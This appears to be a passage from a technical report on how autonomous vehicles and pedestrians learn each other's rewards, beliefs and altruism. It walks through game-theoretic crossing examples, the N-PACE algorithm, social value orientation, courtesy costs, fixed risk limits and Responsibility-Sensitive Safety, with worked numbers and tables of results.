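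The crossing shows the same effect with simpler numbers. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, the vehicle averages about 43 points and the pedestrian 42. If the vehicle wrongly concludes that the pedestrian always waits, it goes every time. The modelled pedestrian waits every time, so the true payoffs give the vehicle 100 and the pedestrian 50. Both scores are higher than in the equilibrium, even though the vehicle's model is wrong. But if the real pedestrian doesn't notice that this vehicle always goes and steps out in 60% of meetings, the vehicle averages −20 and she averages −70.

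The full-information equilibrium is therefore a reference point that results can exceed, but approaching it, as BISIRL does, is a better sign. The test that matters, though, would pair the learned robot policy with a human who acts on her true reward.

The crosswalk scores have the same limitation, because Mao and colleagues calculated them in the same way. Both parties' rewards came close to those with full information, which is encouraging because a badly wrong model of the human would probably have shifted at least one of them. But different behaviour can earn similar totals, and the researchers did not report how closely the learned reward matched the true one.

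### From a simulated human to a pedestrian

The human at the crosswalk is a program with one fixed reward, and the researchers computed its behaviour with the same kind of learning algorithm as the robot's. Kalantari and colleagues found that real pedestrians do not reliably follow equilibrium strategies. Real pedestrians may also change their behaviour once they notice that a robot is adapting to them, and BISIRL does not model a human who acts to influence what the robot learns.

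Mao and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their method, which assumes that the robot can observe everything relevant. At a real crossing, the robot often can't tell whether a pedestrian has seen it, and this matters more than almost anything else about her. Without that information, the robot could mistake distraction for indifference to a collision, as Sadigh's car did.

The robot also needs to meet the same human many times while that human's reward stays the same, but a vehicle may meet a particular pedestrian only once, for a few seconds. In practice it would have to pool its meetings with many people and fit one reward to all of them. A reward fitted to the earlier mix of hurried and cautious pedestrians would at best predict the average behavior for everyone, so under the table's payoffs the vehicle would wait even for cautious pedestrians who would have let it pass.

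## Two cars at an intersection that learn about each other

A vehicle that meets a pedestrian once, for a few seconds, has to learn about her during the meeting. She is also learning about the vehicle, and her first steps depend on her mistaken beliefs about it. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026) presents N-PACE, an algorithm for encounters in which both parties learn at once. Many earlier methods assume that the other party is an "expert" who already knows the learner's aims.

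### Hesitation mistaken for preference

The running table shows what goes wrong under that assumption. Suppose the vehicle has decided to stop, but the pedestrian thinks there is a 30% chance that it will go. Going is then worth 25 points to her and waiting 43, so with β = 0.05 she goes 29% of the time. A vehicle that assumes she knows it is stopping expects her to compare 100 points with 40 and go 95% of the time. To explain the 29%, it must conclude that crossing first is worth about 22 points to her instead of 100, which mistakes her doubt that it will stop for a lack of interest in going first.

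When two cautious cars make this mistake about each other, both may speed up. As an invented example, suppose each car approaches an intersection at a speed, in metres per second, of

6 + its own urgency − ½ × its estimate of the other's urgency.

Both cars have an urgency of 4, but each initially estimates the other's at 8, so both approach at 6 metres per second. If each car assumes that the other knows its urgency is 4, it expects the other's speed to be 4 plus the other's urgency. It therefore concludes from the observed speed of 6 that the other's urgency is only 2. Each then thinks the other is yielding and speeds up to 9, although both would have chosen 8 if they had known each other's urgency. A car that allowed for the other's mistaken estimate would expect a speed of 2 plus the other's urgency, and would correctly infer an urgency of 4.

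Ren, Elliott and colleagues (2019), in *How Shall I Drive?*, simulated a similar misreading. A cautious car met an aggressive one that did not know the first car was cautious, and after 17 steps the aggressive car was creeping forward at a fifth of full speed. Two aggressive cars would both creep like this, but an aggressive car that knew the other was cautious would drive at full speed. The cautious car assumed that its caution was known, so it expected an aggressive car to drive at full speed and a cautious one to stop. Creeping was closer to stopping, so it took the other car to be cautious and kept going until step 37, when it had to back off abruptly. When it also considered that the other car might be wrong about it, it recognised that the other car was aggressive in time to stop before the intersection.

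The benefit of allowing for the other car's error depends on how wrong the cars' initial beliefs are. In *When Shall I Be Empathetic?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) started two simulated cars with a shared belief that both were probably aggressive, or that both were probably not. When the belief was false, cars that allowed for the other's error received a higher total reward because they had fewer collisions. When the belief was true, allowing for error made little difference. The researchers set out only to show that some starting positions produce the benefit, so we can't infer from the result how often it would occur in traffic.

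Understanding the other car's beliefs also does not determine which car goes first. In another simulation by Ren and colleagues, two identical cautious cars alternated indefinitely between a high and a low speed because both reacted to the same thing at the same time.

### Two estimates in each car

In N-PACE, each car's cost depends on a parameter θ. In the traffic tests, θ is the weight on staying clear of the other car, so a low θ means an aggressive driver. A car knows its own θ and sees both cars' movements. It keeps an estimate of the other's θ and a second estimate of what the other currently believes about its own. Every tenth of a second, it does the following:

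1. It solves the game using its own true θ and its estimate of the other's, and carries out the first action of the solution.
2. It solves the game again using both estimates. This predicts what the other car will do, and also what the other car expects it to do.
3. It compares both predictions with what the two cars actually did, and corrects both estimates.

The basic correction is a gradient step,

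new estimate = old estimate − α × (predicted action − observed action) × (change in predicted action per unit of the estimate),

where α sets the learning rate. The tests use a Bayesian version, in which each estimate also has a variance that affects how fast it moves.

In the second step, a learner that treats the other car as an expert would use its own true θ, whereas N-PACE uses the other car's current belief about that θ. If both cars start with the same pair of estimates and know each other's learning rule, they compute the same two estimates throughout the encounter without exchanging messages. Each car still acts on its own true θ, so the other can learn about that θ from its actions.

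To solve the game, N-PACE uses the same kind of linear-quadratic approximation as GS-CIOC, but around a rough plan for both cars instead of a recorded encounter. It solves the approximate game, uses the solution as the next plan, and repeats until the plan stops changing, which gives a local Nash equilibrium.

### When the estimates converge

In the invented example, treating the other car as an expert does less harm over time, because the assumption gradually comes true as the other car learns. But the errors can also feed each other. If a car's error is its estimate minus the truth, each update gives

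new error = own error − α × (own error + c × the other car's error),

where c is how strongly each car's speed responds to its estimate of the other. With c = ½ the errors die out if α is small. With c = 1.5, suppose one car overestimates by 2 and the other underestimates by 2. Each update then multiplies both errors by 1 + ½α, so they grow however small α is. In N-PACE the other car's error drops out of the formula, and the factor is 1 − α.

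Soltanian and Zhang prove a general version of this result for games in which each agent's action depends linearly on its own θ, as is typical when θ is a destination. In these games, N-PACE's estimates converge if the learning rate is small enough, while the expert assumption can fail at any learning rate. The proof does not cover their traffic tests, where θ multiplies the penalty for getting too close, which changes the curvature of the cost. The proof also requires actions to keep revealing information about θ, and the Washington recordings showed that ordinary driving may not.

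An earlier version of the algorithm for linear games needs less information. In *PACE*, Soltanian and Zhang (2025) considered cases such as two robots carrying an object, where each sees how the object moves but not the force the other applies. They proved that the estimates reach a bounded region around the true values.

### Landing, merging and crossing

The first test of N-PACE is a simulated spacecraft landing with two agents. A simulated human steers and knows only the horizontal position of the landing site, while an autonomous agent controls the thrust and knows only the vertical position. With N-PACE, both learned the missing coordinate and landed close to the site. When each treated the other as fully informed, their estimates overshot and they landed elsewhere. A controller that fitted a simple rule to its partner's past actions also missed. Both agents had the lowest total cost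 with N-PACE.

In the second test, one car merges into another's lane. On a scale from 0 to 100, the cars' true values of θ are 5 and 80, but each starts by assuming that the other's is 100, the most cautious value. Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in the preprint of *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, reported that the cars collided when both used the expert assumption but merged safely with N-PACE. The test is weak evidence about safety because they chose the starting conditions to show this contrast, and because the printed penalty for closeness peaks at the safe distance and falls when the cars get closer than that.

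In the third test, two cars cross an intersection at right angles and control only their acceleration. Soltanian and Zhang ran each method on the same 300 pairs of randomly drawn aggressiveness values. This test is more informative because it covers so many pairs and because its penalty keeps rising as the cars approach each other.

| Method | Collisions in 300 runs | Average time to cross (s) | Average control effort (m/s²) |
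|---|---|---|---|
| Both know both values of θ | 0 | 1.497 | 5.00 |
| Each treats the other as an expert | 13 | 1.593 | 4.92 |
| Each plans for the worst possible θ | 2 | 1.651 | 6.23 |
| N-PACE | 4 | 1.599 | 4.86 |
| N-PACE with signalling, η = 0.1 | 1 | 1.521 | 5.42 |
| N-PACE with signalling, η = 1 | 0 | 1.499 | 5.44 |
| N-PACE with signalling, η = 10 | 0 | 1.489 | 5.45 |

N-PACE reduced collisions by about two thirds compared with the expert assumption, but it didn't make the cars any faster. Its estimation error was also lower, though the researchers only plot the error and give no figures. They attribute the four remaining collisions to the time N-PACE needs to learn, since a car may have to commit before its estimate is good enough. Planning for the worst case led to fewer collisions than plain N-PACE but did not prevent them all, and it took the most time and effort.

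We can use these rates to compare the methods, but not to conclude that any of them is safe. A method with no collisions in 300 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to about 1%, which is far too high for driving on a street.

### Showing intent through movement

The last three rows of the table use a further feature of N-PACE. Because a car predicts how the other will update its belief, it can choose movements that make the belief more accurate. It does this by adding a term to its cost,

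η × (the other's next estimate of θ − the true θ)²,

where η is the weight on being understood. To keep the calculation manageable, the car looks only one update ahead.

In the invented example, a car with an urgency of 4 approaches at 6 metres per second, while the other car estimates its urgency at 8 and expects it to approach at 10. If the other car corrects its estimate by half the difference in speed, the estimate falls from 8 to 6. If the first car slows to 4 metres per second, the estimate falls to 5. The first car slows more than its own progress requires so that the other learns sooner that it is in no hurry. If the penalty for deviating from its preferred speed is the square of the difference, it will choose 5.2 metres per second with η = 1 and 4 with η = 4.

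Soltanian and Zhang prove that a larger η never increases the other car's error after the next update, a corollary they title "Intent communication never hurts". The result covers only that error at a single moment, with the other car's action held fixed, so signalling can still have drawbacks. In the intersection test, it raised control effort by about 12%, but the signalling cars crossed almost exactly as fast as fully informed ones. They had no collisions, compared with four for plain N-PACE, though that difference could be due to chance.

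N-PACE's extra term always rewards honest signalling, whereas the informed agent of Li and colleagues can leave a false belief uncorrected. Rewarding honesty is a design choice, because a car that can predict how another will learn could also use that prediction to hide its aim. In one of Ren and colleagues' simulations, a cautious car made another cautious car yield by appearing aggressive, but when it tried this with a truly aggressive car, it had to back out of the intersection. The term therefore makes sense for cars meant to coordinate, but a competitor would have a reason to leave it out.

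### What each side has to know

N-PACE assumes that each party knows how the other learns and where its estimates started. This is reasonable for cars of one design, since the manufacturer can install the same learning rule and starting estimates in all of them. Such cars could also transmit their values of θ by radio, which would be faster and more accurate. The case for learning from movement is strongest where communication is unavailable or insecure. Soltanian and Zhang give the example of drones that avoid communicating for cybersecurity reasons.

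They also tested what happens when the assumption is only roughly true. In the merging task, each car started with an estimate of 100, but the other car assumed a starting point drawn at random from 30 to 170. In all 50 runs, N-PACE still converged to the true values and did better than the expert assumption. The same was true when the cars were wrong by up to 55% about the variance of each other's starting beliefs, which changes how fast they expect each other to learn. With starting errors larger than 70%, the estimates began to diverge. In every run, however, each car used the kind of learning rule that the other expected. The tests did not include a car that learned in a different way, did not learn, or already knew the answer.

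A pedestrian could be any of these. She may have met the same model of vehicle every day for a year, or she may be looking at her phone. The doubtful pedestrian from the beginning of this section shows how much the vehicle's guess about her matters. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the vehicle will go, and crossing first is worth 100 points to her.

| Chance of the vehicle going that it thinks she expects | Inferred value to her of crossing first |
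|---|---|
| 0% (the expert assumption) | 22 |
| 20% | about 68 |
| 30% (correct) | 100 |
| 50% | 204 |

Guessing 20% is much better than assuming that she knows the vehicle will stop, but guessing 50% is worse. So replacing the expert assumption with a model of the other agent's beliefs helps only if the model is approximately right.

Soltanian and Zhang suggest using data to infer the learning rule that people follow. They cite *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023), a study of people operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control. Each person had an internal model of how the robot worked and revised it by acting and seeing what happened. The robot used a model of this learning to plan actions that would influence it and help the person become a better operator. Soltanian and Zhang also cite cognitive research that describes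 people as Bayesian learners. These are plausible starting points, but Soltanian and Zhang did not test N-PACE with people. A person practising with one robot also provides much more evidence about how she learns than a pedestrian who is in view for a few seconds.

Ren and colleagues' method does not need to assume how the other party learns. It tries every combination of what the other party wants and might believe, and keeps those that best match the observed action, but several may fit equally well. A pedestrian who hesitates may not care about going first, or she may doubt that the vehicle will stop. Slowing early would distinguish these explanations. With the payoffs above, once she sees that the vehicle is stopping, she will go 95% of the time if crossing first is worth 100 points to her, and 29% of the time if it is worth 22.

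## Measuring how much each party cares about the other

A pedestrian may also let a vehicle pass to spare its passengers a delay. Most of the methods so far omit this motive and leave the pedestrian's welfare out of the vehicle's own reward. The simplest way to add both is to count the other party's reward as part of each party's own.

### A weight on the other party's reward

Let r₁ be the vehicle's own reward and r₂ the pedestrian's. A vehicle with altruism weight λ tries to maximise

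r₁ + λr₂.

At λ = 0 it is selfish, at λ = 1 it counts her points and its own equally, and below 0 it gains from her losses. Suppose it believes that she will go with probability q. In the running table, going is then worth (100 + 50λ) − q(200 + 200λ) to it, and waiting is worth (40 + 40λ) + q(10 + 60λ). It should therefore wait when q is above

(60 + 10λ) / (210 + 260λ).

Psychologists express the same idea as an angle φ, called social value orientation (SVO). A person with angle φ maximises cos φ × r₁ + sin φ × r₂. If φ is between −90° and 90°, dividing this by cos φ gives r₁ + tan φ × r₂, so λ = tan φ.

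| λ | SVO angle | The vehicle should wait when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −27° | 68.8% |
| 0 | 0° | 28.6% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 19.1% |
| 1 | 45° | 14.9% |
| no upper limit | 90° | 3.8% |

Equal concern for the pedestrian roughly halves the risk the vehicle accepts, but further concern lowers it by less and less. Even a vehicle that cares only about the pedestrian accepts a risk of nearly 4%, as it did when both shared her reward. At the other extreme, a vehicle with λ below −0.6 would rather collide with her than let her pass.

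To measure the angle in a laboratory, psychologists ask people to divide imaginary money between themselves and a stranger. The common "slider measure" has six such choices and gives angles from about −16° to 61°, equivalent to a λ between −0.29 and 1.83. In *Future of nature, our future*, a study of attitudes to the environment, 77% of the Polish participants and 83% of the Swedish ones counted as prosocial. This task is very different from deciding at a kerb whether to cross.

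### Two considerate parties can still get stuck

If both parties have λ = 1, each tries to maximise the sum of both payoffs. That sum is 150 whichever party goes first, so neither minds the order any more. But both pure equilibria remain, and each party still has to know what the other will do.

In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each now goes 14.9% of the time. They collide in 2.2% of meetings, compared with 6.6% for selfish parties, but both wait in 72%, compared with 55%. The vehicle averages about 46 points and the pedestrian 45, only slightly more than the 43 and 42 that selfish parties get.

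When both parties have λ above 1, they conflict again because each would rather the other went first. Unequal concern can be more useful. For example, a selfish pedestrian and a vehicle with λ = 2 both prefer that the pedestrian goes first, although the opposite order is still an equilibrium. Yang and colleagues found complementary SVO angles in human play.

### Estimating concern from merging traffic

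In the influential paper *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) tried to infer these angles for drivers on the road. They learned drivers' rewards from recordings of a Californian motorway and treated each encounter as a game. For every candidate angle, their program computed the path a driver with that angle would take in equilibrium. The closer this path was to the real one, the higher the probability the program assigned to the angle.

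They tested the predictions on 92 merges against a baseline that treated other drivers as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Compared with this baseline, modeling the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the squared position error by 5%. Using the best fixed angle for each encounter in the game reduced it by 18%, and continually updating the angle reduced it by 25%. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than those already in the lane.

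In one merge, both drivers looked selfish after two seconds and no gap opened. By the fifth second, the driver in the lane had dropped back, and the estimate for that driver had become more prosocial. After the merge, that driver closed the gap and looked selfish again. These changing estimates are useful for prediction, but it would be strange for a person's concern for others to change so quickly. The driver may have noticed the other car late and dropped back to avoid a crash. Merging drivers may look competitive because their lane is about to end, so they lose more by waiting. If a model underestimates that loss, it will make drivers who are in a hurry look hostile.

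*SocialTraj* (2025) estimates that, in a similar merge, the angle of the driver who made room rose to about 135° and then fell to about 22°. Beyond 90° the weight on one's own reward is negative, so a driver at 135° would be trying to lower their own reward. The tangent is also misleading at 135° because it gives λ = −1, the same value as for an openly hostile driver. The estimated angle probably reflects something that the model's rewards left out.

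Attitude to risk could also distort an estimate of how much someone cares about the other party. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight. A standard formula for this, with its parameter set to 0.6, treats a 5% chance of a collision as about 13%. A pedestrian who thinks this way will wait more often, and an observer could mistake her fear for consideration. Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, therefore inferred rewards, attitudes to risk and depth of reasoning together. In a simulated navigation task, their method recovered the rewards more accurately than one that assumed indifference to risk.

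*Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) models a driver's personal goals and cooperativeness as two separate unknowns. This is sensible, but it may not be possible to distinguish the two from the driver's behaviour.

### Three motives for the same behaviour

Suppose a vehicle and a pedestrian have both stopped, and she can either go first or wave the vehicle through. In the running table, she gains 50 points by going first, and the vehicle loses 50. With λ = 0.5, going first is worth 50 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 points more to her than yielding. With β = 0.05, she goes first 78% of the time. A selfish pedestrian who gains only 25 points would go first just as often, and so would a hostile one who gains nothing but enjoys holding the vehicle up.

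Now let each of them meet a second vehicle, which is in a greater hurry and loses 120 points by waiting.

| Pedestrian | Her own gain from going first | λ | Goes first, vehicle loses 50 | Goes first, vehicle loses 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried but considerate | 50 | 0.5 | 78% | 38% |
| Selfish | 25 | 0 | 78% | 78% |
| Hostile | 0 | −0.5 | 78% | 95% |

No number of meetings with the first vehicle would distinguish the three, but a few with the second would. The example is easy because the observer knows what each vehicle loses. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) showed that changing partners can also work when the observer has to infer everyone's rewards at once.

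### What changing partners can establish

In their model, n agents take part in a Markov game. Each agent i has an intrinsic reward rᵢ, which depends on the state and its own action, and a fixed altruism weight λᵢ. It acts to maximise

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (the average intrinsic reward of the other agents).

This formula includes both limiting cases from earlier in the report. If every λ is −1, the rewards add up to zero, and if every λ is n − 1, all agents have the same reward. In a two-player game such as the crossing, the rewards are the same when λ = 1 for both players.

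The observer sees how agents behave in a noisy equilibrium, where each responds to the others with noisy rationality. Even if the observer knows every λ, it can't fully determine the intrinsic rewards from one group's behaviour, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. For example, we can assign each state an arbitrary score and, at every step, add the next state's expected discounted score to an agent's reward and subtract the present state's score. Over the whole game, these changes cancel except for the starting state's score, which the agent can't affect. Every plan's total reward changes by the same amount, so the agent behaves exactly as before.

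The additions stop cancelling when the partner changes, because the same action then leads to different states. A pedestrian who pauses at the kerb may soon have a clear road with one driver but end up in a stand-off with another. A false reward that explains her behaviour with the first driver will then generally fail to explain it with the second.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, the observer can identify every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to an added constant. The members behave differently enough if a matrix comparing where the agent's actions lead in the two groups has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. For encounters between two agents, observing three agents in all three possible pairs can be enough.

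The proof, in the preprint of the same paper (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025), rules out the ways an observer with the wrong λ might still explain the data. Changing the agent's own reward doesn't work, because each group would need a different correction. Rescaling the partners' rewards doesn't work, because it would change how those partners behave. The state values can't make up the difference either, because the condition on the matrix lets them shift only by a constant.

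The result depends on three strong assumptions. All agents must know one another's intrinsic rewards, which is reasonable for colleagues but not for strangers at a crossing. Each agent must also have the same λ toward everyone, which excludes a pedestrian who makes way for ambulances but not for taxis. Finally, all agents must share the same β. If one agent is half as consistent as assumed, her rewards will look half as large as they are, and a partner who cares about her will appear to have twice the true λ.

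Villin and Dimitrakakis also treat the noisy equilibrium as unique for any given rewards, but the running table has three when β = 0.05 for both parties. In one, the vehicle goes 95% of the time and the pedestrian almost never does. Another reverses their roles, and the third lies in between. An observer may still be able to infer rewards from one settled pattern, but recordings that mix several patterns could mislead.

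### Random games and an unfriendly kitchen

The paper develops two practical methods from this idea. One, DRP, computes the noisy equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and weights, then calculates how probable that equilibrium makes the recordings. The other, PORP, first works out which policies could have produced the recordings, then favours rewards under which those policies are close to a noisy best response. PORP needs much less computation because it never has to solve the game. It can also be used when agents are not quite in equilibrium, although Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether its measure of error describes human irrationality.

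They first tested both on randomly generated games with 512 states, in which three of four agents play at a time. Each agent's λ was between −5 and 5. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, from either one group or all four groups. The table shows the error in λ, on a scale where random guessing would score 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP | 0.024 | 0.352 |
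| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

MAMQL is Haynam and colleagues' method, and MAAIRL is an older adversarial method. Both were given the true β, while PORP and DRP had to infer it. Changing partners made a large difference to PORP but only a small one to DRP, which did surprisingly well with a single group. DRP probably benefited from its prior over rewards and from the agents following exactly the kind of equilibrium it assumes. In games with four players, DRP was less reliable and got worse with more data.

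The second test was a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs and could get in each other's way by blocking the pot. One liked delivering dishes, one liked cooking, and one liked both. All were slightly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0. After learning from 1,000 recordings, the program replaced one chef with an AI partner whose λ the researchers could set anywhere from −8 to 8. They compared how well the remaining chef did with this partner and with one that knew the true rewards.

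| Method | Error in λ | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the chef's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP, all three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| PORP, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

Most of PORP's advantage over MAMQL came from seeing the chefs with different partners. With all three pairs, it produced helpful partners even though none of the chefs it had learned from was helpful. However, the chefs were programs that met the method's main assumptions, so the test shows what the method can do under good conditions, not how well it would learn from people.

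### How a kind setting can do harm

Raising the AI partner's λ was meant to make the partner kinder to the other chef. With MAMQL, it did not make the chef better off, and in some cases it made the chef worse off.

In the crossing example, suppose a very considerate pedestrian, with λ = 1.5, would gain 50 points by going first, while the vehicle would lose 50. Going first is then worth 50 − 75 = −25 to her, and she waves the vehicle through 78% of the time. An observer who assumes she considers only her own reward will conclude that she gains 25 points by waiting. If the vehicle relies on this estimate and its own altruism weight is λ, it values going first at 50 + 25λ points more than yielding. A larger λ therefore makes it favor going first more strongly, and she loses 50 points each time it does. With the correct estimate, the difference would be 50 − 50λ, so the vehicle would yield once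 λ was above 1.

The opposite mistake could happen in the kitchen. If a chef stands in front of the pot to annoy a colleague, a program may infer that the chef enjoys standing there. A partner that tries to help will then leave the pot to that chef, and no food will get cooked. Villin and Dimitrakakis did not trace the harm in their test to a particular mistake of this kind, but both examples show how trying to help can do harm. A larger λ gives more weight to the program's estimate of what the other party wants, including any errors in that estimate.

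### Courtesy as the extra cost to someone else

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* takes a narrower view of what a car owes to others. A car that counts a driver's whole cost also counts delays it has nothing to do with, which could make it too cautious. The proposed courtesy term covers only the inconvenience that the car adds:

courtesy cost = max(0, driver's cost under the car's plan − driver's cost in a reference case).

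The car minimises its own cost plus a weight times this term. It gets no credit for leaving the driver better off than in the reference case. The reasoning is that people feel a loss more than a gain of the same size.

The effect of the courtesy term depends on the reference case, and choosing one amounts to deciding who has the right of way. The paper considers three options: the car is absent, the car does all it can to help, or the car carries on as before. At our crossing, the pedestrian would get 100 points in either of the first two cases, so she loses 50 if the car goes first. Since she can never get more than 100, the courtesy term then leads to the same choices as λ. In the third case, she would have had to wait anyway, so she loses nothing if the car goes first. No amount of courtesy will then make the car yield, although a collision would still lower its own reward. In a simulation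 with a driver turning right, the courteous car likewise yielded under the first two definitions and went first under the third.

To see whether people are courteous, the researchers fitted a cost function to 100 recorded lane changes and tested it on another 53. When the function included a courtesy term, the predicted paths were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This is consistent with courtesy, but leaving a larger gap also reduces a driver's own risk of being hit from behind, so self-interest may explain part of the result.

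Later work combined the two approaches. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses an SVO angle between 0° and 45° to balance a car's own cost against its courtesy cost. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) adds the pedestrian's objective to the vehicle's reward. The vehicle learns by trial and error, so most of the computation happens before it meets anyone. Neither paper determines how large the weight should be. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* says the weight is hard to set and warns against simply copying human drivers, since we may want cars to be more considerate than people.

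### Can saved time pay for someone else's risk?

In any weighted sum, a large enough time saving for the vehicle can outweigh an added risk to the pedestrian. Suppose the vehicle is full of late passengers, and going first is worth 1,000 points instead of 100. With λ = 1, the vehicle should go unless the chance that she steps out is above 71%. Raising λ to 5 lowers this threshold only to 42%. This is troubling because the passengers get the benefit while she bears much of the danger without being asked.

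Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describe patents by Google and later Waymo in which a vehicle compares actions by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. The patents include harm to pedestrians but don't specify who decides how large each harm is, and they don't show what the companies' cars actually do. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* found a similar trade-off across whole simulated roads. In moderate and heavy traffic, a strategy called "Egoism" kept vehicles moving better than one called "Altruism" but was less safe.

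Surveys suggest that people accept some trade-offs between risks. Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. On average, they moved it away from the car with more passengers, even though this increased the total chance of a collision. They did so even when they imagined riding in the self-driving car themselves. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants were willing to put the driver at risk to save pedestrians, even when the pedestrians' risk was somewhat lower than the driver's. But participants in both studies were weighing one person's safety against another's, and were not asked how many minutes saved would justify a greater risk to a stranger.

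One reply is that all driving trades time against risk, since a vehicle that accepted no risk could never drive, and that the problem is the numbers chosen. If the pedestrian's collision loss were 10,000 points instead of 150, the vehicle with λ = 1 would go only when q was below 0.7%. That limit is much better, but it rises again, to 8.6%, with the late passengers on board.

A better reply is to limit what the sum can decide. Schwarting and colleagues let the SVO angle choose only among plans that satisfy separate safety constraints. The angle then determines who waits, and a plan that breaks the constraints is ruled out however much time it would save. However, the constraints apply to the movements that the model predicts, so a driver or pedestrian who does something else could still be hit.

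## Safety as a fixed limit

Instead of weighing the pedestrian's safety against its own reward, a vehicle can first rule out every plan that endangers her too much and then choose the best of the rest for itself. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, state this as a constrained problem. The robot looks for

the plan with the lowest cost to itself, subject to P(collision at any time during the plan) ≤ δ,

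where δ is a limit that the designers choose. In their demonstration, a small quadcopter flies around a walking person with δ set at 1%.

### How a weight and a limit come apart

At the crossing in the running table, a vehicle that goes will collide with probability q, the chance that the pedestrian also goes. A limit of 1% therefore allows the vehicle to go only when q is at most 1%. A penalty can produce the same choices. If the vehicle loses C points in a collision, it should go when q is below 60/(C + 110), which equals 1% when C is 5,890.

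If the late passengers are back on board, going first is worth 1,000 points instead of 100. The threshold then becomes 960/(C + 1,010), and the two rules no longer agree.

| | Going first is worth 100 | Going first is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest q at which the vehicle goes, penalty fixed at 5,890 | 1% | 13.9% |
| Highest q at which the vehicle goes, limit fixed at 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Progress the limit costs the vehicle when q is 5% | 55 points | 910 points |

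The pedestrian's risk rises under a fixed penalty when the passengers are in a hurry, whereas a fixed limit keeps her risk the same and the passengers lose time instead. To keep the risk at 1% with a penalty, the designers would have to raise it to 94,990 points, about 16 times its current value, and change it again for the next set of passengers.

Some journeys, such as an ambulance's, are worth more risk than a single limit would allow. A legislature can publicly set a different limit for ambulances, which seems better than letting each vehicle work out its own exemption based on how much its passengers value their time.

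A 1% limit on the risk of a collision is far too high for a street, because a vehicle that took that risk in each of 100 meetings would have a 63% chance of hitting at least one person. The limit also applies only to the vehicle's own estimate of the risk. With the earlier pedestrian, who crossed in 60% of her meetings, a wrong guess about how consistently she chooses could lead the vehicle to take almost six times the permitted risk without detecting it.

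Using road tests to check the true probability of an accident is hardly practical either. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) considers a target of one fatal accident per billion hours of driving. Checking whether a car meets that target would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

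### A distance rule built on reasonable assumptions

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that needs no probabilities. It specifies what other road users might reasonably do and requires the car to be safe against all of those actions. The researchers present RSS as a mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law.

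The simplest case is one car following another. The rear car must keep a distance of at least

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, w the front car's speed and ρ the rear car's reaction time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a while it reacts and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

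If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must brake by at least b, from the end of the reaction time until the gap is safe again. RSS calls this the "proper response". The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction over time. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room for the proper response, which brings it back to a safe gap or to a halt. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that this part of RSS rules out collisions under its assumptions.

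For a stationary obstacle, or a pedestrian standing in the road, the last term is zero. If the car also holds its speed while reacting, it needs vρ + v²/2b. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s²,

- at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) it needs 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres;
- at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) it needs 4.2 + 5.8 = 10 metres.

The braking part grows with the square of the speed, so a modest reduction in speed saves a lot of distance.

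The rule also determines how long the vehicle can keep learning about a pedestrian. In the earlier intersection example, the vehicle is 30 metres from the point of conflict, travelling at 10 metres per second, and the pedestrian is 3 metres from it, walking at 1.5 metres per second. The vehicle needs 13.3 metres to stop, so it can watch her for about 1.7 seconds before it must either brake or commit to continuing. At a steady pace she would have walked 2.5 of the 3 metres by then, so whether she has slowed is good evidence of what she will do.

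The assumptions matter at least as much as the mathematics. Suppose two cars follow each other at 50 km/h, with the reaction time and braking above. If the front car brakes no harder than the rear one, 7 metres is enough. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the rear car needs 13 metres, and if it could stop instantly, 23 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car that expects others to stop instantly has to treat every moving car ahead as if it stood still, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the assumed values. An overview by the engineering association IEEE (2022) cites a German regulation that sets one of them, allowing an automated vehicle to assume that those ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

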